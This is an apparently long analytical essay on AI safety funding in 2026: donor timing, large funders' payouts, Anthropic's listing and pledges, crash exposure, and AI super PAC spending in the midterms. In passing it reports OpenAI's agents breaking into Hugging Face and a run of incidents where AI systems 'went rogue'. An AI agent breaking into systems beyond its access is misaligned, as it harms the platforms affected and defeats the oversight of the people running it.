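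In the reverse case the small donor should wait, even allowing for the risk of being too late. At a 7 percent return, the $200,000 becomes $214,000. If there is a 40 percent chance that AI makes the money useless before next year, waiting is worth 0.17, almost six times as much as giving now. Giving now would be better only if that chance were above about 90 percent.

A donor in Dickens's position can use the same reasoning to decide whether to hold a dollar for another year. Suppose the investment return is 5 percent, the chance of a singularity within the year is 9.4 percent (an even chance within seven years) and the field's total funding grows by 20 percent. A dollar given next year then does 1.05 × 0.906 / 1.20, or 0.79, times as much good as a dollar given now. To justify waiting, better information would have to make next year's dollar about 26 percent more effective. Peter McCluskey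 similarly commented on Dickens's post that he expects other people's donations to increase and that this significantly influences his own.

*Despite billions of extra funding* gives a reason to doubt that the advantage of giving early is so large. It argues that, for people focused on the long-term future, the total a cause will ever receive matters more than how much it gets in a particular year. If so, money that everyone expects to arrive later already reduces the value of a gift today. In the example, $200,000 would raise the eventual total from $11 million to $11.2 million, and its timing would hardly matter.

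This is more plausible for a stock of research results than for an organisation. A charity with $1 million this year can't easily use $10 million well next year, and an extra $200,000 now might pay for the managers it would need. The ninefold advantage is probably too high for research that keeps its value, but a small donor can still do a lot by helping a charity prepare for larger gifts.

### When the large donor adjusts

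In the two-donor example, the large donors stick to their plans. Suppose instead that one large donor has the whole $11 million and wants the charity to have equal funding in both years. Whichever year the small donor gives the $200,000, the large donor adjusts so that the charity gets $5.6 million each year. The gift still helps, but its timing makes no difference.

In Trammell's work on patient philanthropy, even a small difference in patience can lead impatient donors to spend early and patient donors to spend late. This gives the impatient donors an advantage, because they can spend early knowing that the patient donors will pay for the later years. A small patient donor can also gain a great deal by waiting if impatient donors control most of the money.

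An impatient donor may achieve less than they expect when a large funder is slow to spend. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* considers someone who gives to a charity that a large funder would otherwise have fully funded. The gift leaves the large funder with more money for later, but some of that money may still be unspent when AGI arrives. If the funder spends a constant share f of its original capital each year and AGI arrives after t years, the gift keeps a fraction f × t of its apparent value, up to a maximum of 1. If the funder spends 5 percent a year and AGI is four years away, the gift loses 80 percent of that value.

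With a range of dates and spending rates, the average loss is smaller. For Open Philanthropy's spending on global health, the article estimated that a small gift kept about 55 percent of its value if AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2039, and about 35 percent if it had an even chance of arriving by 2030. The same reasoning applies to AI safety wherever a large funder would have paid for the project anyway.

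A small donor can avoid this loss by choosing projects that the large funder would turn down. Suppose the large funder supports anything at least seven times as good as giving cash to poor people. At the 55 percent rate, a gift to a charity 7.5 times as good as cash is worth only about 4.1 times as much as cash, so a project five times as good that nobody else would fund is the better choice. *We need unhobbled donors* also recommends that small donors seed new projects before the large funders are ready, and suggests that a funder who later expands one of these projects could pay a rebate to its early supporters.

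When the large funder is instead spending too fast, a patient donor does better to wait until that funder runs out of money. But *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* argues that donors in general should be spending faster, mainly because AGI may come soon.

Donors who disagree about timing can also trade, much as people bet on AI timelines. In the article's example, Bob wants to save and Alice wants to spend. Bob gives his yearly donation to Alice's preferred charities for a few years, and afterwards Alice puts hers into Bob's preferred savings or charities. If AGI makes money useless before Alice's turn, Bob gets nothing back, but the money he wanted to save would have become useless too.

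## The AI safety money of 2026

Donors who want to give before the large funders need to know when those funders will pay out. In 2026 the large funders paid out far more for AI safety than in any earlier year. Anthropic, its founders and its staff also promised much larger sums to charity, but hardly anyone can spend that money before spring 2027.

### What funders pay out now

The largest funder is still Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and is backed by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it was on track for more than $1 billion for the year. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

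Grantees won't spend all of that billion in 2026. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their owners, gets more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI gets $68 million over three years.

The largest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit that was about a month old when it announced the money in July. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts that at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. Resolution wants to use AI to speed up rigorous alignment research, including mathematical theory, and either get higher confidence that a system is safe or find out why that is hard. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million. Coefficient Giving is holding the other $52 million, almost a third of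 the total, until Resolution can use it, which depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

The table takes its figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November. Many of them are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
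| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | about $17 million | about $53 million |

The 2025 column totals about $570 million and the 2026 column about $1.85 billion, though some money appears twice because funders also give to each other. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own reporting because Manifund added up two whole funds from the public grants list.

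The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised the most relative to what it has paid. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes technical safety, cybersecurity and economic disruption, but he gave no schedule. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. Manifund could find only three named people working on AI resilience there. The foundation also planned to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last until about 2050.

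### Anthropic's listing

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reviews the charitable promises that depend on that price. The table restates them all at $83 a share.

| Source | Value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable announced |
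| Shares pledged by staff, plus the company's match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 5 percent of the company. About half the staff take part in the pledge scheme, and Anthropic matches each share they pledge with three more for long-time staff and one more for newer staff. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, until mid-May or a little sooner if the company reports its first-quarter results earlier. The seven founders have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

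The founders' promise is the least certain of these. They say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, but Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges' value also changes with the share price. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. A month later, the same pledges were worth $112 billion.

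Gifts may be slow even after the lock-up ends. Many staff are likely to put their shares in donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects more urgency from people who made their money in AI (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimated that new giving would reach roughly $40 billion a year if OpenAI also lists and donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. He said he had "basically no idea" how much of it Coefficient Giving would handle (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

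### The case for giving first

Supporters of early giving think some work can't wait for the new donors' money. Existing donors lose a little if they give too early, but if they give too late, nobody else can make up for it, because the new donors can't sell their shares yet.

Politics is their most urgent example, since what candidates and officials decide about AI in 2026 will shape what people campaign on in 2028. The type of money matters as well as the timing. Most safety money in the United States is held by tax-deductible charities, which can do only limited lobbying. A group that wants to lobby freely needs donors who will give up the deduction, and large foundations rarely can. The law also caps direct gifts to a candidate's campaign at about $7,000 per donor, so a thousand ordinary donors can directly give a campaign more than one billionaire can.

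Training people also takes time. A student choosing in 2026 between a job at an AI lab and one in safety may need a year or two to become useful, and money held until 2028 can't be used to recruit her now. An organisation that wants officials and reporters to trust it in 2028 has to start building a record now.

Seed funding may have the largest effect. New large funders will at first choose among existing organisations, so whoever funds a project's first year helps decide which projects others later expand. *Regranting in 2026* cites Timaeus, a research group that received a small grant through Manifund in 2023, and connects it to the $160 million for Resolution. According to the article, that grant alone would justify the entire $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme has spent. But the example was chosen after the grant had succeeded, so it doesn't show what an average seed grant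 is worth.

Small donors' money is also useful because it doesn't come from Coefficient Giving or a lab. METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation and still be seen as an independent evaluator. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that the organisation could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones it made with Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Many grantees want less than half their budget to come from any one funder, so a dollar from elsewhere can let them accept about one more from Coefficient Giving. The cost-effectiveness estimate is over a year old. Coefficient Giving's spending has since roughly tripled, so groups that limit their reliance on one funder probably need even more outside money now.

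The value of giving first depends on how much of the new money reaches AI safety. Suppose the funders in the first table keep giving $1.85 billion a year. If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion goes to safety, the total rises to $5.85 billion, and with logarithmic returns a dollar given before that does 3.2 times as much good as a dollar given after. If only a hundredth goes to safety, the earlier dollar does 1.2 times as much good. In the two-donor example the later money was certain and ten times as large, but here nobody has a good estimate of how much will come. Anthropic's first gifts don't settle the question, as they include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, with a food bank among the first recipients, and $200 million for research on AI and jobs.

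Small donors have lost some of their advantage in speed over large funders. Critics complained in the middle of the year that strong projects wait three to six months for an answer from the large funders. Coefficient Giving has since approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution waited six weeks for its $160 million. Coefficient Giving now also favours giving quickly, for much the same reason as small donors. It considers money received today worth more than money that arrives in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Small donors can still fund lobbying and groups that need independence from the main funder.

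### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, published in March, Hazell (2026) guessed that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. To distribute $1.85 billion a year, each would have to place $31 million to $62 million on average. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected a new recruit at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He wrote that if he can't fill a post, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

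Granting an extra $4 billion a year would take about 130 more grantmakers if each handled $30 million a year, or 40 if each handled $100 million. Muehlhauser had to extend his application deadline because too few people applied. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy because there are too few grantmakers.

A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund didn't see why money should ever sit idle. He named five groups, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million immediately. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might be short of money. The group may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or its extra projects may be worthwhile but fall below the funder's standard. It may also have only recently become able to use more money, or be waiting for someone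 to have time to review it.

More staff would solve the last two problems. But funders choose their standard for grants, and a funder that lowered it could give away much more immediately without hiring anyone. "Absorptive capacity" therefore depends partly on the lowest grant quality funders will accept.

There is little evidence on how grant quality changes as spending grows, but it is fairly encouraging up to a point. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in about a year, its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million, and the team thinks the good done per dollar stayed about the same. However, the team was judging its own work, and nobody has a comparable result for a billion dollars. In global health, where the measurements are better, GiveWell lowered its threshold this year from eight times its benchmark to six (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*),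 so a grant that only just qualifies now does a quarter less good per dollar than one that only just qualified before.

AI safety seems to be heading the same way, judging by its funding per worker. The field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, or roughly $500,000 of philanthropic money for each. Even if the workforce has grown by 40 percent since, the 2026 figure is about $1.2 million per worker. Some of that will pay for computing power that researchers need. Coefficient Giving is also encouraging grantees to raise salaries, and Resolution pays well above normal nonprofit rates. Higher pay can usefully attract people from the labs, but when it moves someone from one safety group to another, donors are mostly paying more for the same work.

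Giving quickly can also do harm beyond wasting money. Under Coefficient Giving's new rules, a typical grant needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main round this year but recommended $63 million. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the organisation behind the fund, said the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Three days after announcing the results, the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, though it had already paid him a smaller grant. None of this was a disaster, but another commenter on Muehlhauser's post considered Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI a worse case, since it may have helped a lab that now worries many of the same donors.

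### Money for projects that don't exist yet

A funder can also hold back because the best recipient hasn't been founded. Muehlhauser listed work that Coefficient Giving wanted to fund but had no good applicants for, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology to verify international agreements. In September the organisation began publicly looking for founders. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites people to start ambitious safety initiatives, with $200,000 to $2 million for a first attempt, up to $20 million for a young organisation and $200 million or more for one that is ready to grow. Coefficient Giving couldn't make that offer if it had already promised all its money to existing groups.

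The break-even rule sets a fairly low threshold for such a project. Assuming, as before, a 7 percent return and a 40 percent chance that money held for three years comes too late, a project that appears in two years has to be about 1.2 times as good as the grant the donor would make today. If the chance of finding a suitable founder is only even, the project has to be 2.5 times as good. A project that fills a serious gap might well be that much better than the last grant on this year's list.

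But anyone who expects the Anthropic money has much less reason to save for that founder. If Anthropic's staff and founders can give tens of billions from 2027, the 2028 project will find other backers, and a small donor's savings will make little difference to it. Saving makes more sense as insurance in case the new money never comes, but only if the savings aren't in AI shares.

### What a crash would do

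Much of the money for AI safety comes from AI companies' shares, so it is plentiful when AI is doing well and would shrink in a crash. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that once Anthropic and OpenAI shares pay for most of the grants that support independent scrutiny of the labs, that scrutiny will depend on how highly investors value the labs. For example, Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's own agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face, relies on grants.

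*AI stocks could crash* raised this worry in 2024, warning that safety donors might see their capital halve, since other speculative investments would probably fall at the same time. Investors saw a smaller fall in October and November 2026, when chip shares lost a quarter of their value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21 percent.

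For a strategy meeting in October, Manifund founder Austin Chen asked how likely a much worse outcome was, in which the leading labs would lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five people who commented on his list of questions thought the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude's estimate was 10 percent (Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, includes the replies). Chen also suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who both fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, are heavily exposed to AI.

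Suppose a fund has 80 percent of its money in AI shares and they fall by 80 percent. If nothing else falls, the fund loses 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. If its other investments also drop by a quarter, it loses 69 percent. After a 64 percent loss, the fund would have to grow to about 2.8 times its size to recover. Its grantees would have trouble well before then, because those that had hired staff for a budget of $10 million might have only $3.6 million.

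Another reply to Chen was that a crash in AI shares may be fine, because funding might be worth much less in that world. If the shares crash because AI has stalled, the danger is further off and there is more time to rebuild funding. Some donors hold AI shares for this reason, a strategy they call mission hedging. They expect to be rich if AI advances fast, which is when their money is needed most.

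A small calculation shows how much depends on that reply. Suppose AI shares either fall by 80 percent over two years or rise by 50 percent, the only alternative is cash, and each doubling of the fund adds the same amount of good. If c is the chance of a crash, the best share of the fund to keep in AI is

share = (1 − c) / 0.8 − c / 0.5

If money matters k times as much after a crash as after a rise, c becomes kc / (kc + 1 − c). The table shows the results, limited to the range from 0 to 100 percent.

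| Chance of a crash | Money matters half as much after a crash | Equally | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 93% | 66% |
| 20% | 89% | 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 68% | 28% | 0% |

If the chance of a crash is 20 percent, the best proportion of a fund to hold in AI shares ranges from 17 to 89 percent, depending only on what money would be worth afterwards. A fund that holds 80 percent in AI shares is either betting that a crash is unlikely or accepting the reply to Chen.

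That reply holds when shares fall because AI has stopped improving, but they can fall for other reasons. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the 5 November drop partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward. Chen mentions that a government could shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival, which would ruin many safety donors without making AI any safer. A fall of a quarter is much smaller than one of 80 percent, but the autumn showed that share prices can fall while the danger is expected sooner.

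Small donors also have reason to consider what the field's other donors own. If the field's money fell by 64 percent and returns are logarithmic, each remaining dollar would do 2.8 times as much good as before. If AI shares soared instead, one more donor's gains would add little. So even a small donor who accepts mission hedging for the field as a whole has a good reason to keep their own savings out of AI.

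### Selling, borrowing and swapping

Selling early is the simplest protection. A fund that sells half its AI shares, leaving 40 percent of its money in them, would lose 32 percent in the same crash instead of 64. But it would also grow by 40 percent instead of 80 if the shares doubled. *Most donors get risk wrong* argues that donors usually hold their AI wealth at enormous risk and then give it away very cautiously, when they should do the reverse.

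The largest holders can't sell quickly. The lock-up prevents the founders and most of the staff from selling. The Public Benefit Fund's 847 million shares are almost as many as the 980 million that Anthropic sold in its listing, so a rapid sale by the fund would probably push down the price.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. When Coefficient Giving and their foundation invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they now donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. This keeps their policy grants free of a financial interest in the companies, but it doesn't protect the safety budget against a crash in any other AI investments they still hold.

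Staff who want to give before May could borrow against what they have pledged, if their lenders and the lock-up terms allow it. The interest is small compared with a possible threefold advantage from giving first. But borrowing doesn't reduce their exposure to a fall in the share price. If an employee with $3 million in shares borrows $1 million to give away and the shares then fall 80 percent, the employee has $600,000 in shares and still owes $1 million.

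For a long-serving employee, the company's match may be a better reason to wait than any forecast. One pledged share becomes four, so even if the share price fell by 80 percent, the four would be worth 80 percent of what the original share was worth before the fall. If giving sooner meant losing the match, it would be the better choice only if the earlier gift were far more useful per dollar or the employee expected a crash nearly that bad.

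A donor swap, like the trade between Alice and Bob, gets money to safety groups now without a loan. A donor with cash set aside for malaria nets gives it to a safety group in January, and an Anthropic employee gives the same amount to the malaria charity in the summer. The two have to decide in advance who bears the loss if the share price falls. An employee who promises a million dollars would have to sell five times as many shares after an 80 percent crash, while promising a fixed number of shares would leave the malaria charity with the loss.

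## Political capital and the 2026 US midterm elections

Anthropic's staff can't sell most of their shares before spring 2027, so that money couldn't help anyone in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Groups that want stronger AI rules had to either spend the money they already had or save it for 2028. They spent heavily and early, mostly on one race in New York, which they lost. The overall result in November favored them, but probably not because of their spending.

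### Who gave the money

Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million of it helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles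 up* (Axios, 2026).

Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards and has separate super PACs to support Democrats and Republicans. Its nonprofit arm said in June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic's initial gift was $20 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Amodei gave $1 million himself, but according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections.

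Several smaller groups joined the safety side. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Anthropic employees also gave unusually large amounts directly to campaigns, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Candidates can spend those gifts as they like, while a super PAC has to run its own advertisements.

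### What happened in the races

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which WYSU (2026) describes as requiring AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the two networks' primary spending. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

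The table shows this race and seven November races where AI groups spent substantial sums. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Safety groups | Industry groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12, primary | $15 million for Bores (D) | $8.1 million against Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
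| Colorado 8 | $1.6 million for Rutinel (D) or against his opponent | | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2 | $960,000 for Marques (R) | | Marques lost |
| Florida 25 | $857,000 for Singer (R) | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina 1 | $612,000 against Buckhout (R) | $509,000 for Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Montana 1 | | $590,000 for Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | | Ricketts won |

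Safety groups spent more than three times as much on Bores as on their five November races in the table combined. They won three of those five, but party explains the results better than AI groups' spending does. Democrats won all six November races against Republicans, whichever side the AI groups were on. Tomorrow Together won all six races it spent in, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), but the party pattern makes this weak evidence that its advertisements worked.

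Democrats had an exceptionally good year. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Other very large donors lost too. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) lists the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas and the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy, who lost his own race.

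Polls on how much voters cared about AI gave different results depending on the question. In one survey cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56 percent called them a crucial or major factor. Both results can be true, because someone can have one main reason for a vote and several lesser ones. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that campaigns win by bringing together voters who care intensely, even if they are a small part of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues add that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet people who vote on one of them alone can swing an election.

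The local ballot measures are clearer evidence because they were only about data centres. Voters in 40 of 41 places rejected unchecked data centre development. But many of them were probably thinking about electricity bills and land, and a law that limits data centre construction doesn't require anyone to test an AI model.

### Whether influence runs down or grows

A group can use up political capital in several ways. A legislator who casts a hard vote for the group in spring may not want to cast another in autumn. A visible campaign gives the other side a reason to raise money, and once one party adopts an issue, the other may turn against it. But a win can add to a group's influence. It shows other politicians that supporting the group is safe, puts allies in office and may produce a law that other legislatures can copy.

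Suppose a win adds a share g to a group's influence, a loss costs it a share d, and every campaign costs a further share f because opponents mobilise. On average, influence grows if the chance of winning is more than

(d + f) / (g + d)

If a win adds 20 percent to a group's influence and a loss takes away 10 percent, the group needs to win only a third of its fights to break even, provided nobody mobilises against it. If opponents mobilise each time and that takes away another 10 percent, it has to win two thirds. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a group that holds back also loses influence, about 40 percent over the two years between elections.

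A group can win more often by choosing easy races, but those wins achieve much less. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future resembles, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that these losses have reduced that fear. The threat of campaign spending may influence lawmakers more before it has been tested in an election.

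The election is good evidence that spending can mobilise opponents. Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. By June its organisers credited their fundraising surge to anger at industry attacks on candidates who supported regulation. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted his donation.

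By autumn, the industry's money had also become a liability for the candidates it was meant to help. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and used the $4.8 million against her. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats and ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. By the time of the important races, spending its reserve on them could have done more harm than good. In the break-even rule, this is a drop in q, the chance of finding a good use for the money in time.

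Safety groups could provoke the same reaction. Opponents can already point out that groups demanding openness from AI labs hide some of their own donors, a practice Transformer criticised in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

Some signs also suggest that the issue is turning partisan. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. But Public First backed Republicans in several close races, and the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee supports a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". Leading the Future itself spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The party divide is much clearer on data centres than on the danger from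 advanced models.

Some of the evidence that influence grows with use comes from the race that safety groups lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A losing candidate has a reason to think so, but Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), also found that industry spending had made AI more visible to voters.

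One election can't show how much of the later interest in regulation came from the safety groups' work, because AI incidents, job fears and electricity prices were changing opinion at the same time. A fair test would compare similar races with and without safety money, but the groups chose their races strategically. It's also too early to know whether the winners will do anything for the groups that backed them. They take office in January 2027, and the groups will find out how much influence they have gained only when they ask for a difficult vote.

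### The case for waiting

A group that holds back in a quiet year can spend when the public is worried, and this argument for waiting looks stronger after 2026. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future's main mistake was failing to foresee the backlash after a run of incidents in which AI systems went rogue. A safety group that had saved half of its June budget for October would have advertised to a more receptive public, though it couldn't have known in June what would happen over the summer.

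Waiting can also protect credibility. One Montana campaign ran an advertisement in which Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so voters will probably know before the 2028 election whether that forecast was right. If nothing dramatic has happened by then, opponents can quote the forecast.

How much credibility a group should lose when a disaster it warned of doesn't happen depends on what it said. Suppose a group puts the yearly risk of disaster at 10 percent, and a listener thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. After three years without a disaster, the listener's confidence in the group's estimate should fall from 50 percent to 43 percent. If the group had instead said that disaster was 90 percent likely within three years, confidence should fall to 9 percent. Real audiences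 may be less forgiving, since campaign advertisements rarely have room for probabilities. A group can limit the loss by campaigning on incidents that have already happened and keeping dated forecasts for people who will read the details.

The third argument for waiting is that rules written early may not fit later systems. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, needed a new category of risk within months. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November version covers catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. This was easy to add while the bill was a draft, but if Congress had already passed the earlier version, Trahan would have needed a second law.

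One argument for spending early is that politicians tend to use the proposals already available when an issue gets attention, and a group can't revise a proposal it hasn't drafted. Democrats won in November without agreeing on what to do about AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider as saying, "There is no plan." Some Democrats want to start with disclosure rules, because California and New York already have them. Others have taken up proposals that safety groups had prepared, such as independent audits of the most advanced models. Trahan released a revised bill within three weeks of the vote, which would have been much harder without an earlier draft and a Republican partner.

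This supports spending early on drafting and alliances, which cost far less than a congressional campaign. It does little to settle whether to spend $15 million on a primary.

### Campaigning when the industry is weak

A group could also save its effort for a financial crash instead of an AI incident. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, written when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, argues that labs short of money would struggle to resist a coordinated campaign while journalists and the public turned against them. It presents a crash as a better moment than a warning shot (an accident serious enough to alarm people), because nobody knows when a warning shot will come and a convincing one would mean AI was already very capable. However, the industry might still find backers, and governments don't always restrict a technology after a disaster.

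Its author also thinks people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. Safety groups would then need a different message and allies they don't have yet, such as artists, privacy campaigners and religious groups. They would have to start developing that message and recruiting those allies before the crash, so even this plan requires early spending.

Several commenters doubted that the opportunity would be so good. Google has plenty of money, and larger companies could rescue or buy a failing lab. A crash would also make computing power cheap, which would help the researchers who remained. Large losses alone don't make a lab politically weak. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and still listed in November at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

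Technology shares fell after the November 2026 election, partly because investors feared that the Democratic victory would slow the building of data centres. A group planning to campaign during a crash should keep its reserve out of AI shares.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, less than three weeks before the election, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill didn't require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could stop a model's release only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not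 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The court test is a serious weakness if the danger develops quickly. The lab that built a dangerous model would hold much of the evidence against it, and by the time officials could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, they might have only days to act. Someone who expects a short critical period might still prefer a power with this weakness to no power at all.

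Whether to accept a weak law depends largely on what it does to the chance of a strong one. Suppose a strong law is worth 1 and the weak law is worth w. A group that refuses the weak law has a chance P of getting the strong one in time. If it accepts, that chance becomes P′. Accepting is better if

w > (P − P′) / (1 − P′)

If P, the chance of getting a strong law without first passing a weak one, is 50 percent, a weak law that rules out a strong one is worth passing only if it has more than half the strong law's value. If the weak law halves that chance, it needs more than a third of the value. If it leaves the chance unchanged, any improvement is worth passing. When P is only 20 percent and the weak law halves it, the weak law needs just over a ninth of the value.

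California's experience suggests that passing a weak AI safety law doesn't rule out a stronger one later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill that Anthropic had lobbied to loosen. He later signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026) calls SB 53 much weaker than SB 1047. In November 2026 California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, though the year's incidents may have prompted these proposals more than SB 53 did.

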